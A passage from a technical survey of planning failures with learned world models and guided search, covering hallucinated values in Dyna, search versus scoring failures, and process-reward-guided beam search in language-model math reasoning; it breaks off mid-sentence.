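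Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call these *hallucinated values*. They hypothesise that updating real states towards the values of simulated states impedes learning. The hypothesis also covers real states that the agent has hardly visited, because their values are almost as arbitrary.

The test compared five forms of Dyna. Two use a model that predicts forwards, from a state to the next one. The other three use a *predecessor model*, which predicts backwards, from a state to one that could have come before it. Starting from a real state, the model predicts an earlier state, and Dyna updates the earlier state's value towards the real state's value. If the earlier state is imaginary, this does little harm, because the agent will never visit it. But if the model takes another step back,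 from the imaginary state to a real one, an ordinary one-step update passes the imaginary state's value on to that real state. A multi-step update avoids this by adding up the predicted rewards as far as the real state where the backward path began, and using only that state's value.

The first test was BorderWorld, a 42 by 42 grid whose border the agent cannot enter. The world model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border, and all values started at 1. The three forms of Dyna that update real states towards simulated ones improved a little and then stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, the cells beside the border had high values and the agents kept heading for the border. The two forms that avoid such updates, the multi-step predecessor method and a one-step predecessor method, earned far more reward.

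The researchers built both the false transitions and the high starting values into BorderWorld, so it shows how the failure works but not how common it is. They therefore ran three standard tasks with models learned from 100,000 recorded steps and with random starting values. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three suspect forms did worse than Q-learning, which uses no model, so their imagined updates were harmful. The multi-step predecessor method did best on all three tasks.

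Some results fit this explanation less well. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of the three suspect forms beat Q-learning. On Puddleworld, the method that takes only one step back did worse than Q-learning, although it never updates a real state towards a simulated one. It probably spread information about rewards too slowly. The multi-step method spreads it faster, so part of its advantage may come from that speed rather than from avoiding hallucinated values.

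Removing only the bad updates is a cleaner test. Jafferjee and colleagues did this in 2020 with a perfect detector of impossible states, and Dyna improved. Zhao and colleagues used a learned detector instead and also saw a significant improvement. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found that MBPO, a more modern Dyna-style method, ended with worse policies when imagined data made up more of each training batch. This is looser support because it doesn't isolate the cause.

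### Correcting the model where the policy goes

Experience cannot correct the value of an impossible state, but it can teach the model to stop predicting that state. An agent collects the data needed for this when it chases a high hallucinated value. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that it doesn't collect this data when a low hallucinated value leads it to avoid a state. When they kept training the models during learning, the gaps between methods narrowed on Cartpole, but the multi-step predecessor method stayed ahead on Catcher and Puddleworld.

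*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measured such a correction in a video game in which two teams of heroes attack each other's towers. On its training games, the world model predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of its predictions came true. On 100 later games, played by a policy that had trained with the model, it predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as there were, and only 29% of its predictions came true. A model that had kept training on the policy's latest real games predicted 1.16 times the true number, and 52% of its predictions came true. The policy trained inside the original model ended slightly below where it started, and one trained inside the updated model finished 9.2 percentage points ahead of it.

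*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports a similar result for a robot arm that picks up cubes. One world model, LeWorldModel, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper had missed it. Searching harder could not help, because the false grasp was the best plan according to the model. The researchers ran the planner on the real task, trained the world model on the planner's failures and then retrained the planner. On the harder setting, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWorldModel and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another world model, PLDM. The researchers could not say when the problem would return.

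### Search failures and scoring failures

A planner with a learned model can fail because it picks a plan that its model overestimates or because it never tries a good plan, and the two failures look the same from the outside. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated them by using tasks for which they already knew a plan that works. When the planner failed, they ran the known plan through the same world model and scored it. If it scored better than everything the planner had tried, they called the case a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the known plan had it come up. Otherwise they called it a *scoring failure*, because some plan the planner had tried scored at least as well as the known plan.

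The planners used the cross-entropy method and scored each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and a goal image, so lower scores are better. In most tests, the known plan was a stretch of a recorded demonstration, and the goal was the state that stretch had led to. On Wall, the known plan was a scripted path through the door. Metaworld is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen. JEPA-WM is closely related to DINO-WM, and V-JEPA-2-AC is a larger world model trained on recordings of real robots.

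| Tasks | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall (64) | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (90) | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa (90) | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

For PushT, Jia and colleagues also checked the labels by brute force. For each of 64 separate tasks, they ran 900 of the planner's 9,000 candidates in the simulator. The best-scoring candidate succeeded on 44 tasks, and a perfect scorer choosing among the same 900 would have succeeded on 47. A better scorer could therefore have prevented at most three of the 20 failures, the same three that the known-plan test had labelled as scoring failures.

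On Metaworld, the problem was the predicted states, not the cost used to score them. Jia and colleagues measured how well the cost separates successes from failures by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the states the arm actually reached, but 0.54 when they computed it from the states DINO-WM predicted.

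Results were even worse for comparisons between plans for the same task. In pairs of one successful and one failed plan, ranking by real outcomes put the success first 98% of the time, but ranking by predictions did so only 25% of the time, well below chance. This is expected from the optimizer's curse, since the search had selected many of the failures because their predictions looked good. In one case, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

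The model also misjudged working plans, predicting a cost of 0.58 when their true cost was 0. The planner's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32, and in every failure their true cost was higher than predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3. The planner was therefore choosing between good plans that the model underrated and bad plans that it overrated.

These labels describe a combination of task, model and planner, and they can change. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal on PushT, scoring failures rose from 3 of DINO-WM's 20 failures to 13 of 25, while 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures. Storing DINO-WM's predictor with less numerical precision had a stronger effect, raising the share of scoring failures from 22% to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits with the same tasks and search. The RoboCasa result is the weakest of the four, because most of its tasks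 only required moving the hand a few centimetres and a robot that stood still passed 69 of the 90.

The scorer may also contribute to failures labelled as search failures. The label means that the cost ranks the finished solution first, but the cross-entropy method uses the same cost to choose where to search next. On Wall, the search often stayed on the starting side, perhaps for the same reason that the straight-line scorer kept the robot against the wall.

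### What more search and demonstrations can fix

Trying more plans mostly finds better ones when prediction errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, but mostly finds plans with larger errors when the errors are large. Jia and colleagues predicted this pattern, then ran a search with four times as many candidates per round on two models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. With DINO-WM, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 on PushT but went from 45 to 43 of 112 on Metaworld, even though both models' predicted costs fell on nearly all tasks in the reported comparison. The contrast was weaker with JEPA-WM, which gained two successes on PushT and seven on Metaworld, a difference that chance could explain.

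Recorded demonstrations helped in both groups, but in different ways. *DemoProp* looks up recorded action sequences in which the robot started near its present position and ended near the desired one. These recordings can be used as a *warm start*, replacing 100 of the 300 random candidates in the first round before the search continues as usual. Alternatively, the robot can carry out the average of the 30 closest recordings without using the model.

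| Tasks | Successes with a warm start | Successes with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | 80 and 79 | 44 |
| Wall (64) | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld, new tasks (168) | 100 and 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (90) | 77 | 88 |

Cells with two numbers give one for each world model. On Wall, the ordinary search had solved 39 tasks, so the warm start fixed most of the problem. Averaging failed there because the recordings pass through the door at different times, so their average may not pass through it at all. On Metaworld, the model was the obstacle. At least one of the same 30 recordings worked on 95% of the 168 tasks, but the model picked a working one on at most 87 (52%).

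Adding the recordings to the final list of candidates raised successes on PushT from 62 to 78 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. All 30 newly solved tasks had been search failures, and none of the ten scoring failures improved.

Averaging relied on a lookup that uses the robot hand's target position, which may not be available elsewhere. Without that information, averaging solved 13 of the Metaworld tasks instead of 127. Much of its lead over the warm start came from placing the hand correctly. When only the object's final position counted, that lead could be due to chance, although averaging still clearly beat letting the model choose.

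The diagnosis explains why the better method changes from one setting to another, but it has limited practical use because it needs tasks with known solutions. In every setting tested, trying both uses of the demonstrations and keeping the better one would have led to the same choice as the diagnosis.

### Planning with the true dynamics

If most failures came from faulty predictions, replacing the world model with the real environment should remove most of them. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMWM* on TwoRoom and on OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Their planner used LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. They ran the true simulator for every candidate instead of the learned predictor, and kept the encoder, latent distance and number of candidates the same.

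Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on OGBench-Cube but fell slightly on TwoRoom, from 87.7% to 85.5%. Gao and colleagues then looked at the candidates in the failed episodes at two points when the planner replanned. No candidate at either point reached the goal in 86 of the 87 failures on TwoRoom and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube.

The paper's own method, IMWM, adds an "intuition model" trained on demonstrations to score how well a sequence of actions fits a given start and goal. The planner starts its search from a retrieved demonstration and can add the learned score to the latent distance. Before planning, a fixed test sets how much weight the demonstrations get, and it can switch them off. With the original, imperfect predictor, this planner succeeded 99.2% of the time on TwoRoom and 94.7% on OGBench-Cube. On these two tasks, guiding the search improved success more than making the predictions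 perfect did.

The experiment rules out faulty dynamics as the main cause of these failures, but the scorer may still have contributed, because the latent distance guided every round of the search. Gao and colleagues report that when a set of candidates contained successes, the distance almost always ranked one of them first. That is a weak test, because successes made up about 93% to 95% of the candidates in those sets, so a random pick would usually have worked too. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* used a harder test, checking whether the latent cost ranks action sequences in the same order as their physical results. For LeWorldModel on PushT, the rank correlation was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. On the cube task, the cost was uninformative even with real outcomes.

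*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* traced failures on the cube task to imaginary grasps, while Gao and colleagues traced them to poor search. Both used LeWorldModel, but with different planners. The planner in the first paper had trained through the world model and succeeded on 83% to 93% of its trials before the correction, so it had fewer search failures left and more practice at finding plans that the model overrated. Gao and colleagues' ordinary planner rarely found such plans. Improving the search on such a task can therefore raise the success rate while making the model's errors responsible for a larger share of the remaining failures.

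## Good states that are underestimated and discarded

A robot usually corrects an overestimate by visiting the cell, but it may never correct an underestimate because it avoids the cell. Suppose its value function overrates the far corner of the left room and rates the doorway at 0.05 instead of 0.66. The robot walks to the corner, earns nothing, and lowers the corner's value. It has no reason to walk to the doorway, so it never collects the experience that would raise the doorway's value, and it may never reach the charger.

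There are exceptions for both overestimated and underestimated states. The cell inside the wall in the Dyna example kept its inflated value because the robot could never enter it. An agent that sometimes acts at random may reach an underestimated state and correct its value.

The same asymmetry appears within a single search, with later scores in place of experience. If a planner extends an overestimated partial plan, the scores of its continuations may expose the mistake. If it discards an underestimated one, there are no continuations to score. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain that when language models reason step by step, a score that is too high can waste computation on a bad line of reasoning, while a score that is too low can permanently remove a good one.

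Underestimating a good plan and overestimating others both make a planner more likely to discard the good one. A planner that keeps the four highest-scoring partial plans discards a good one only if at least four others score higher, and those others may be overestimated. The planner can therefore discard a good plan even when that plan's own score is accurate.

### Delaying a branch or deleting it

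*Best-first search* keeps a list, called the frontier, of every state it has found but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the best score next. A low score only moves a state down this list, whereas beam search deletes every state outside the beam.

The straight-line scorer, which trapped the robot's beam search near the wall, does less harm to best-first search. The search explores 11 or 12 of the left room's 15 cells, depending on how it breaks ties, then finds the doorway and goes directly to the charger. Beam search would need a beam of about 12 cells to do the same.

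A search is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists, given enough time. Best-first search is complete in a finite world like this one, however bad its scores are, as long as it never rules out a state. Beam search is not complete. Monte Carlo tree search also returns to neglected branches, because an action's exploration bonus grows while it goes untried. After 100 visits to a state, the bonus is 2.1c for an action tried once and 0.3c for an action tried 50 times.

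Completeness is a weak guarantee, because a complete planner may take longer than anyone can wait to find a solution, and that solution may not be good.

### Why A* tolerates only one kind of error

A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, scores each state on the frontier by adding the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, then explores the state with the lowest total. It guarantees the lowest-cost solution if the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it is never higher than the true remaining cost.

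Suppose the lowest-cost route has cost C. Until A* finishes, some state on that route is on the frontier. The cost of reaching that state is exact and the estimate of its remaining cost is not too high, so their sum is at most C. A* explores that state before any complete route with a cost above C, so it cannot finish with the higher-cost route.

Straight-line distance is admissible for the robot because each move covers one cell. It puts the start 2 moves from the charger when the true number is 10, yet A* still finds the shortest route. An estimate of remaining cost that is too low makes a state look better than it is, so admissibility allows A* to overestimate how good a state is but not to underestimate it.

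Learned estimates usually break this condition. Training typically reduces the average error and penalises overestimates no more than underestimates. Suppose a network puts the doorway 20 moves from the charger instead of 5, so the doorway's total is 25. If a second door allowed a 16-move route with accurate estimates, A* would return that route instead of the 10-move one. With only one door, A* would still find the route through it, but only after exploring every state with a lower total.

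If no estimate is more than d too high, the same argument shows that the route's cost is at most C + d, provided A* reopens a state when it finds a lower-cost path there. But we rarely know a value of d that holds for a network's estimates at every state. Multiplying the estimates by a small fraction makes overestimates less likely, but it also makes the estimates less useful for guiding the search. If every estimate is zero, A* is still guaranteed to find a lowest-cost route, but it explores in all directions equally.

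### Guided reasoning and repeated sampling

Most experiments on discarded states use language models to solve mathematics problems. The partial plan is an unfinished solution, called a *prefix*. There are too many possible next steps to list, and generating each one takes a lot of compute, so these systems often use beam search.

The simplest alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently. Its *coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the coverage of repeated sampling and verifier-guided search. It tests the language models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on grade-school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. The search used two scorers, a value model that estimated the chance of reaching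 a correct answer and a process reward model that judged whether each step was correct.

Guided search beat repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution per problem. On GSM8K, guided search with the process reward model led by over 20 percentage points at one solution, but it was behind by the time there were 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook guided search with the value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the lead of guided search with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points, by the difficulty of the MATH problems. For the last row, Yu and colleagues left Level 5 problems out of the training data.

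| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, untrained | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors guided search because it generated eight candidates for every step it kept, or about eight times as many steps as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. This extra computation partly explains its early lead, but it still fell behind later. However, coverage matters most when an exact checker can pick out the correct solution, as with formal proofs or tested code. Without a checker, another method has to choose among the 32 answers.

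To explain the search's failures, Yu and colleagues looked at every point where the value model chose which prefixes to keep. They called a prefix valid if the language model could finish it correctly in at least one of several attempts (4 on GSM8K and 16 on MATH). In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the setting, the language model had generated valid prefixes and the search had dropped all of them. In the rest, the language model had generated no valid prefixes at some step. Most of these failures are therefore scoring failures, like those on Metaworld, but they involve unfinished plans.

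As the number of candidates for the first step increased to 256, the share of problems with at least one valid candidate kept rising, but the share for which the scorer selected a valid one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell.

A further test replaced "keep the top eight of 64" with a random draw that favoured higher scores. At the highest setting, the draw was nearly uniform, so the scores hardly mattered. It still kept a valid prefix more often than the strict ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the Level 5 problems not used in training. This is probably because the top eight were often similar prefixes with the same mistake, while a random eight were more varied. The test covered only the selection step, so it doesn't show how many more problems a whole search would solve.

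### Tree search against best-of-N

When only one answer counts, the usual alternative to tree search is *best-of-N*, which generates N complete solutions, scores each once and returns the best. It never discards a partial solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-N with several tree searches on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The language model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scorer was the process reward model released with it.

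| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, scored on the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, four prefixes kept | 71.9 |
| Greedy search, one prefix kept | 71.6 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search generated considerably more text than best-of-8 for no measurable gain. The gaps in performance could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that these searches are worse.

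At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, so the scorer often missed a correct answer that was available. Its scores were also less correlated with the correctness of the final answer earlier in a solution, at about 0.37 ten steps before the end compared with about 0.5 near the end. Beam search has to delete prefixes early, when the scores are least reliable. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which Cinquin and colleagues think is why it had the best average rank among the tree searches.

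Best-first search performed worst even though it discards nothing, and it completed fewer solutions than the other methods. It probably kept returning to promising early steps until its budget ran out, which can make even a complete search fail in practice.

### How a bad prefix can outrank every good one

Joo and Klabjan model this failure as an extreme-value problem. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. At a given step there are G viable prefixes and B non-viable ones, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring prefix. Each score is the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ.

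Write Γ for the largest lead that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one before the random errors. Then for any number λ,

chance of keeping a non-viable prefix ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^G × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^B],

where Φ(x) is the chance that a Gaussian error stays below x standard deviations. The proof sets a cutoff at λ above the best viable prefix's score before random error. The first factor is the chance that every viable prefix has an error below λ and so stays under the cutoff. The second is a lower limit on the chance that at least one non-viable prefix rises above it. When both happen, the search loses every good prefix. This is the optimizer's curse applied to deletion.

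If one viable prefix leads each of 15 non-viable ones by 2σ, the formula gives a failure chance of at least 20%. The exact chance, which can be calculated in this simple case, is about 40%.

| Viable prefixes | Non-viable prefixes | Prefixes kept | Chance of losing every viable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 40% |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 11% |
| 1 | 63 | 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 60 | 1 | 20% |

A wider beam helps because more bad prefixes have to score too high at once to push out a good one. But the risk recurs at every step. If each of ten steps had an 11% chance of discarding a viable prefix, the prefix would survive all ten about 30% of the time.

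The last two rows both have 64 candidates. Extra candidates do harm when nearly all of them are bad, but help when the number of good ones grows in proportion. Independent noise therefore does not fully explain why selection stopped improving in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. It also cannot explain why choosing nearly at random beat choosing by rank, because if errors were independent and good candidates had a real lead in score, the top eight would do better than a random eight. The scorers probably made the same mistake on many similar prefixes. Joo and Klabjan say that their Gaussian model does not cover such shared errors, which they treat separately.

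A prefix that contains an error may still be viable, because a language model can notice the mistake and correct it. The more often a model does this, the fewer prefixes are hopeless.

Shared errors can make extra candidates harmful even without random noise. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) considers a problem whose solution starts with a rare, hard step, and a scorer that always prefers a common, easy one. If each candidate has at least a 10% chance of being the easy step, the chance that at least one candidate is easy is at least about 34% with four candidates and 97% with 32. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate drops the hard step whenever an easy one appears.

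*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for beam search that scores prefixes by how likely the language model is to write them. If the correct prefix is not always the likeliest, there are problems on which a search that keeps only one prefix loses the correct one at least three times in four, however many samples it draws. Even when the correct prefix is the likeliest, rare words that happen to be sampled can push it out of the beam. For some problems where the correct next word has a probability of 1 in C, ordinary beam search needs more than about C²/16 samples per prefix to lose the answer less than half the time. If the search first discards words that appear too rarely in the sample, the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to C.

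### Keeping prefixes that differ

If similar prefixes share errors, a planner can protect itself by keeping prefixes that are not alike. The *maximin* search of Joo and Klabjan chooses the set of prefixes with the highest

(sum of the scores) − B × √(sum of the similarities).

Here B is a penalty weight, and the second sum covers every ordered pair in the set, including each prefix paired with itself. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is computed from the scorer's internal representation of each prefix. The penalty is the largest total error the set could have if the scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes, so the search picks the set with the best worst-case total.

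Suppose two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.70, and the search keeps two. Ranking by score keeps the near copies. Maximin with a penalty weight of 0.5 keeps the 0.90 prefix and the unrelated one, because that pair has a value of 1.60 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, while the near copies have a value of 1.78 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.78. If the unrelated prefix had scored 0.55, maximin would have kept the near copies. The method keeps good prefixes that would otherwise narrowly miss the beam, but not those that the scorer rates far too low.

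Joo and Klabjan tested maximin with two small language models and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions.

| Language model | Budget | Best-of-N | Plain guided search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
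| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Maximin beat plain guided search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over plain guided search, but the paper's results give about 3% to 28%. Most of the relative gains come from two competition sets of only 30 problems each, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7% is a gain of 88%.

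The extra running time was only 0.27% at the smaller budget, because comparing prefixes takes far less time than writing them. The need to choose B is a larger drawback. On 100 problems, plain guided search solved 76%, while maximin with a fixed weight solved between 71% and 78%, depending on the weight. A rule that sets the weight from how much the scores vary within each solution reached 79%. With only 100 problems, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

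### Rescoring uncertain steps

A planner can also check whether a low score is reliable before acting on it. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) run the scorer several times on the same step, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the scores vary widely, the step is probably unlike the scorer's training data. In one beam search, an incorrect step scored 0.85 and a correct one 0.76, so the incorrect step ranked higher. But the variance of the incorrect step's score was 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the correct step.

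The search proceeds as follows:

1. Score every candidate seven times and record the average and the spread.
2. Separate the candidates with a large spread from the rest.
3. Add a small bonus to the average of each uncertain candidate. If the result comes within 0.04 of the best reliable candidate, or exceeds it, score the uncertain candidate more times.
4. Give each candidate a number of continuations that rises with its updated average.

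A correct step in unusual wording can survive a low first score in this way. The method has a fixed-rule version and a version in which a small trained network adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search. Averaged over 15 combinations of language model and scorer and over budgets from 4 to 256 solutions, the MATH-500 accuracies were:

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.1 |
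| Beam search | 64.6 |
| DORA, which spreads its effort over distinct lines of reasoning | 68.8 |
| Uncertainty-aware search, fixed rules | 70.6 |
| Uncertainty-aware search, trained | 72.4 |

All the methods had the same computing budget. Writing one step took 571 milliseconds and scoring it once took 32, so scoring a step seven times took about two-fifths as long as writing a new one. The trained version also needed 500 rounds of training on MATH problems. When Song and colleagues removed the uncertainty estimates from the fixed-rule version, accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points in the three combinations they tested, so the estimates contributed to the gain.

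Song and colleagues also prove that the accuracy lost to unfamiliar steps grows more slowly with solution length than under plain ranking. The proof assumes that the scores are right on average across the random switch-offs, and that the number of scores per step keeps growing. A scorer that consistently underrates a good step violates the first assumption. Its scores vary little, so the search treats them as reliable and gives the step few or no continuations.

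### Would better scorers remove the problem?

These searches may fail because the scorers are poor. Yu and colleagues trained their process reward models on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset they found noisy, and did not test larger scorers or more training data. Song and colleagues ran the same five language models with three scorers, so their results allow a direct comparison. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500.

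| Scorer | Beam search | Best-of-N | Language models for which beam search did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 57.4 | 61.4 | 1 of 5 |
| Skywork | 67.6 | 65.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 68.8 | 65.7 | 4 of 5 |

Beam search did worse than best-of-N with the weakest scorer, but usually did better with either of the other two. This only partly supports the reply, because using the scores more carefully still helped a lot: with the Qwen scorer, the trained uncertainty-aware search averaged 75.6%, nearly 7 points above beam search. With both better scorers, beam search did not beat best-of-N when the language model was Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest one. Cinquin and colleagues also found no advantage for search when they used a strong language model with the Qwen scorer. Pruning helps less when most complete solutions are already correct.

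Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, disagree about which error matters more. They argue that rejecting correct steps merely slows a search down, while accepting wrong ones limits how good it can get. Suppose a share p of complete solutions is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct solution but also a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

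p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, accuracy is one third, however many solutions the model writes. If the scorer instead accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones, accuracy approaches 100% as the model writes more solutions, because it eventually writes a correct one that the scorer accepts.

The proof is sound for best-of-N, where rejecting one solution has no effect on the next. Beam search extends only the prefixes it kept at the previous step, so rejecting one can remove every route to the answer. Even in best-of-N, the result requires the scorer to accept some correct solutions to the given problem. If only one method works and the scorer rejects every solution that uses it, drawing more samples doesn't help.

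Agrawal and colleagues also report how often current scorers make each error. One Qwen process reward model accepts 95% of correct steps but also 69% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B accepts only 52% of correct steps, along with 26% of wrong ones. With the Qwen scorer, a good prefix is therefore more likely to be discarded because wrong ones score too high than because it scores too low itself. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect next steps cut the share of wrong steps accepted from 69% to 47% and raised the accuracy of guided search by up to 22%. This is further evidence that better scorers help, even when they still accept many wrong steps.

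Search can help most when complete solutions are rarely correct. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 steps right, only about one complete solution in a million is correct, but a search that recognises correct steps needs just a few candidates per step. He et al. prove a version of this for their filtered beam search. The main source of search error in their method depends only polynomially on solution length, while the guarantees for best-of-N can worsen exponentially with length.

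*Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose the order in which a language model fills in the parts of its answer. With matched computation, tree search averaged 74.5% on six reasoning and coding benchmarks, compared with 63.8% for beam search and 61.8% for best-of-N. Both alternatives did worse than the model with no extra search, which scored 68.0%. Best-of-N ranked answers by a confidence score rather than a process reward model, and the weakness of that score may explain part of the gap.

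Other systems make deletion less final. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) lets the language model occasionally erase what it has written and try again, and proves that this can limit how far a scorer's errors build up. *KARL* (2026), a system for research questions, generates two candidates at each step and keeps the one that a small value model rates higher. It repeats the search N times and combines the answers, for example by a vote weighted by the value model. A good step lost in one run can survive in another, unless the value model underrates it every time.

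## Subgoals that do not exist or can no longer be reached

A planner can rate every real state correctly and still fail, because its proposer may suggest a subgoal that the agent cannot reach. A value function estimates what a state is worth to an agent that is already there, so it does not measure whether the agent can get there. Zhao and colleagues point out that Dyna, MuZero and many other methods treat any state that their model can generate as reachable.

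### Reachability within a budget

Zhao and colleagues define a subgoal as a set of states, together with a test of whether the agent is in one of them. Let D be the number of steps until the agent first passes this test, if it starts in its present state and follows its controller, the policy that carries out the detailed movements. If the agent never passes, D is infinite. With a budget of τ steps, the chance of arriving in time is

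P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + P(D = 2) + … + P(D = τ),

and the subgoal is reachable within the budget if this chance is above zero.

The doorway is five moves from the robot's starting cell, so a controller that has learned the way can reach it with a budget of five moves but not four. By this definition, a controller that moves at random can also reach it in five, because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right moves. A practical planner therefore needs a threshold higher than "above zero" or has to weight each subgoal by the chance of reaching it.

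A subgoal that covers several states is workable if the agent can reach at least one of them. For example, an agent can achieve "Stand within one cell of this point" even when the point is inside a wall, provided there is open floor on either side. Zhao and colleagues prove that removing every unreachable state from such a set does not change the chance of reaching the subgoal.

### Four reasons a subgoal can be out of reach

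| Why the robot cannot arrive | Example | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The state cannot exist | Standing inside the wall | Nothing |
| An earlier step cut the state off | The charger, once a closet door has locked behind the robot | A different starting state |
| The budget is too small | The charger in eight moves, when it takes ten | More steps |
| The controller is not good enough | The doorway, for a controller that always turns back below the top row | A better controller |

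Zhao and colleagues call only the impossible and cut-off states hallucinated. They count the other two kinds as feasible because some controller would eventually reach them. A planner with a fixed controller and a fixed budget wastes steps on all four kinds, but the remedies differ. The planner should always reject an impossible state. A cut-off state may be an excellent subgoal in the next episode, so a check has to consider the agent's current state as well as the proposed one. If the budget is too small, a closer subgoal on the same route may be enough.

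Researchers can check whether the controller is at fault by giving it subgoals known to be good. *Mind the Gap* (2026) did this on PushT, replacing the proposed subgoals with states from later in a recording. The controller then succeeded 73.3% of the time, so it could do most of these tasks. *Dream What I Can* (2026) uses a simulated robot arm and tests each step from one subgoal to the next separately. It replays the simulator up to one subgoal, hands over to the controller, and counts a success if the relevant objects end up within 5 centimetres of their positions in the next subgoal.

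Some definitions of feasibility ignore what the controller is able to do. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, labels a subgoal infeasible if, for example, a required file is unavailable or an earlier step is missing. It labels subgoals on the assumption that the agent will take appropriate actions, so a subgoal beyond the agent's skill still counts as feasible.

### The sword, the shield and the monster

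States can become unreachable only where some steps are irreversible. To study such states, Zhao and colleagues built a grid called SwordShieldMonster. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to find a sword and a shield, then defeat a monster, which earns the only reward. The episode ends early if the agent enters one of the randomly placed lava cells or approaches the monster without both items. A safe route to success always exists.

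The agent cannot drop an item once it has picked it up. States fall into four classes: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. Of the 16 ways to pair the agent's present class with the class of a proposed state, seven would require the agent to drop an item. For example, an agent with only the sword can never reach a state with only the shield, even though it may have been in many such states in earlier episodes.

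The proposer in these experiments generates pictures of the whole grid. About 3% of its proposals were impossible, and about 5% showed states the agent could no longer reach. An impossible proposal could look plausible, such as the agent surrounded by lava, or absurd, such as a grid with no agent. Unreachable proposals were least common when the training targets came only from later in the same episode, and more common when they could also come from earlier in the episode or from other episodes.

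### How an impossible arrival inflates a plan's value

Zhao and colleagues write the value of pursuing a subgoal as

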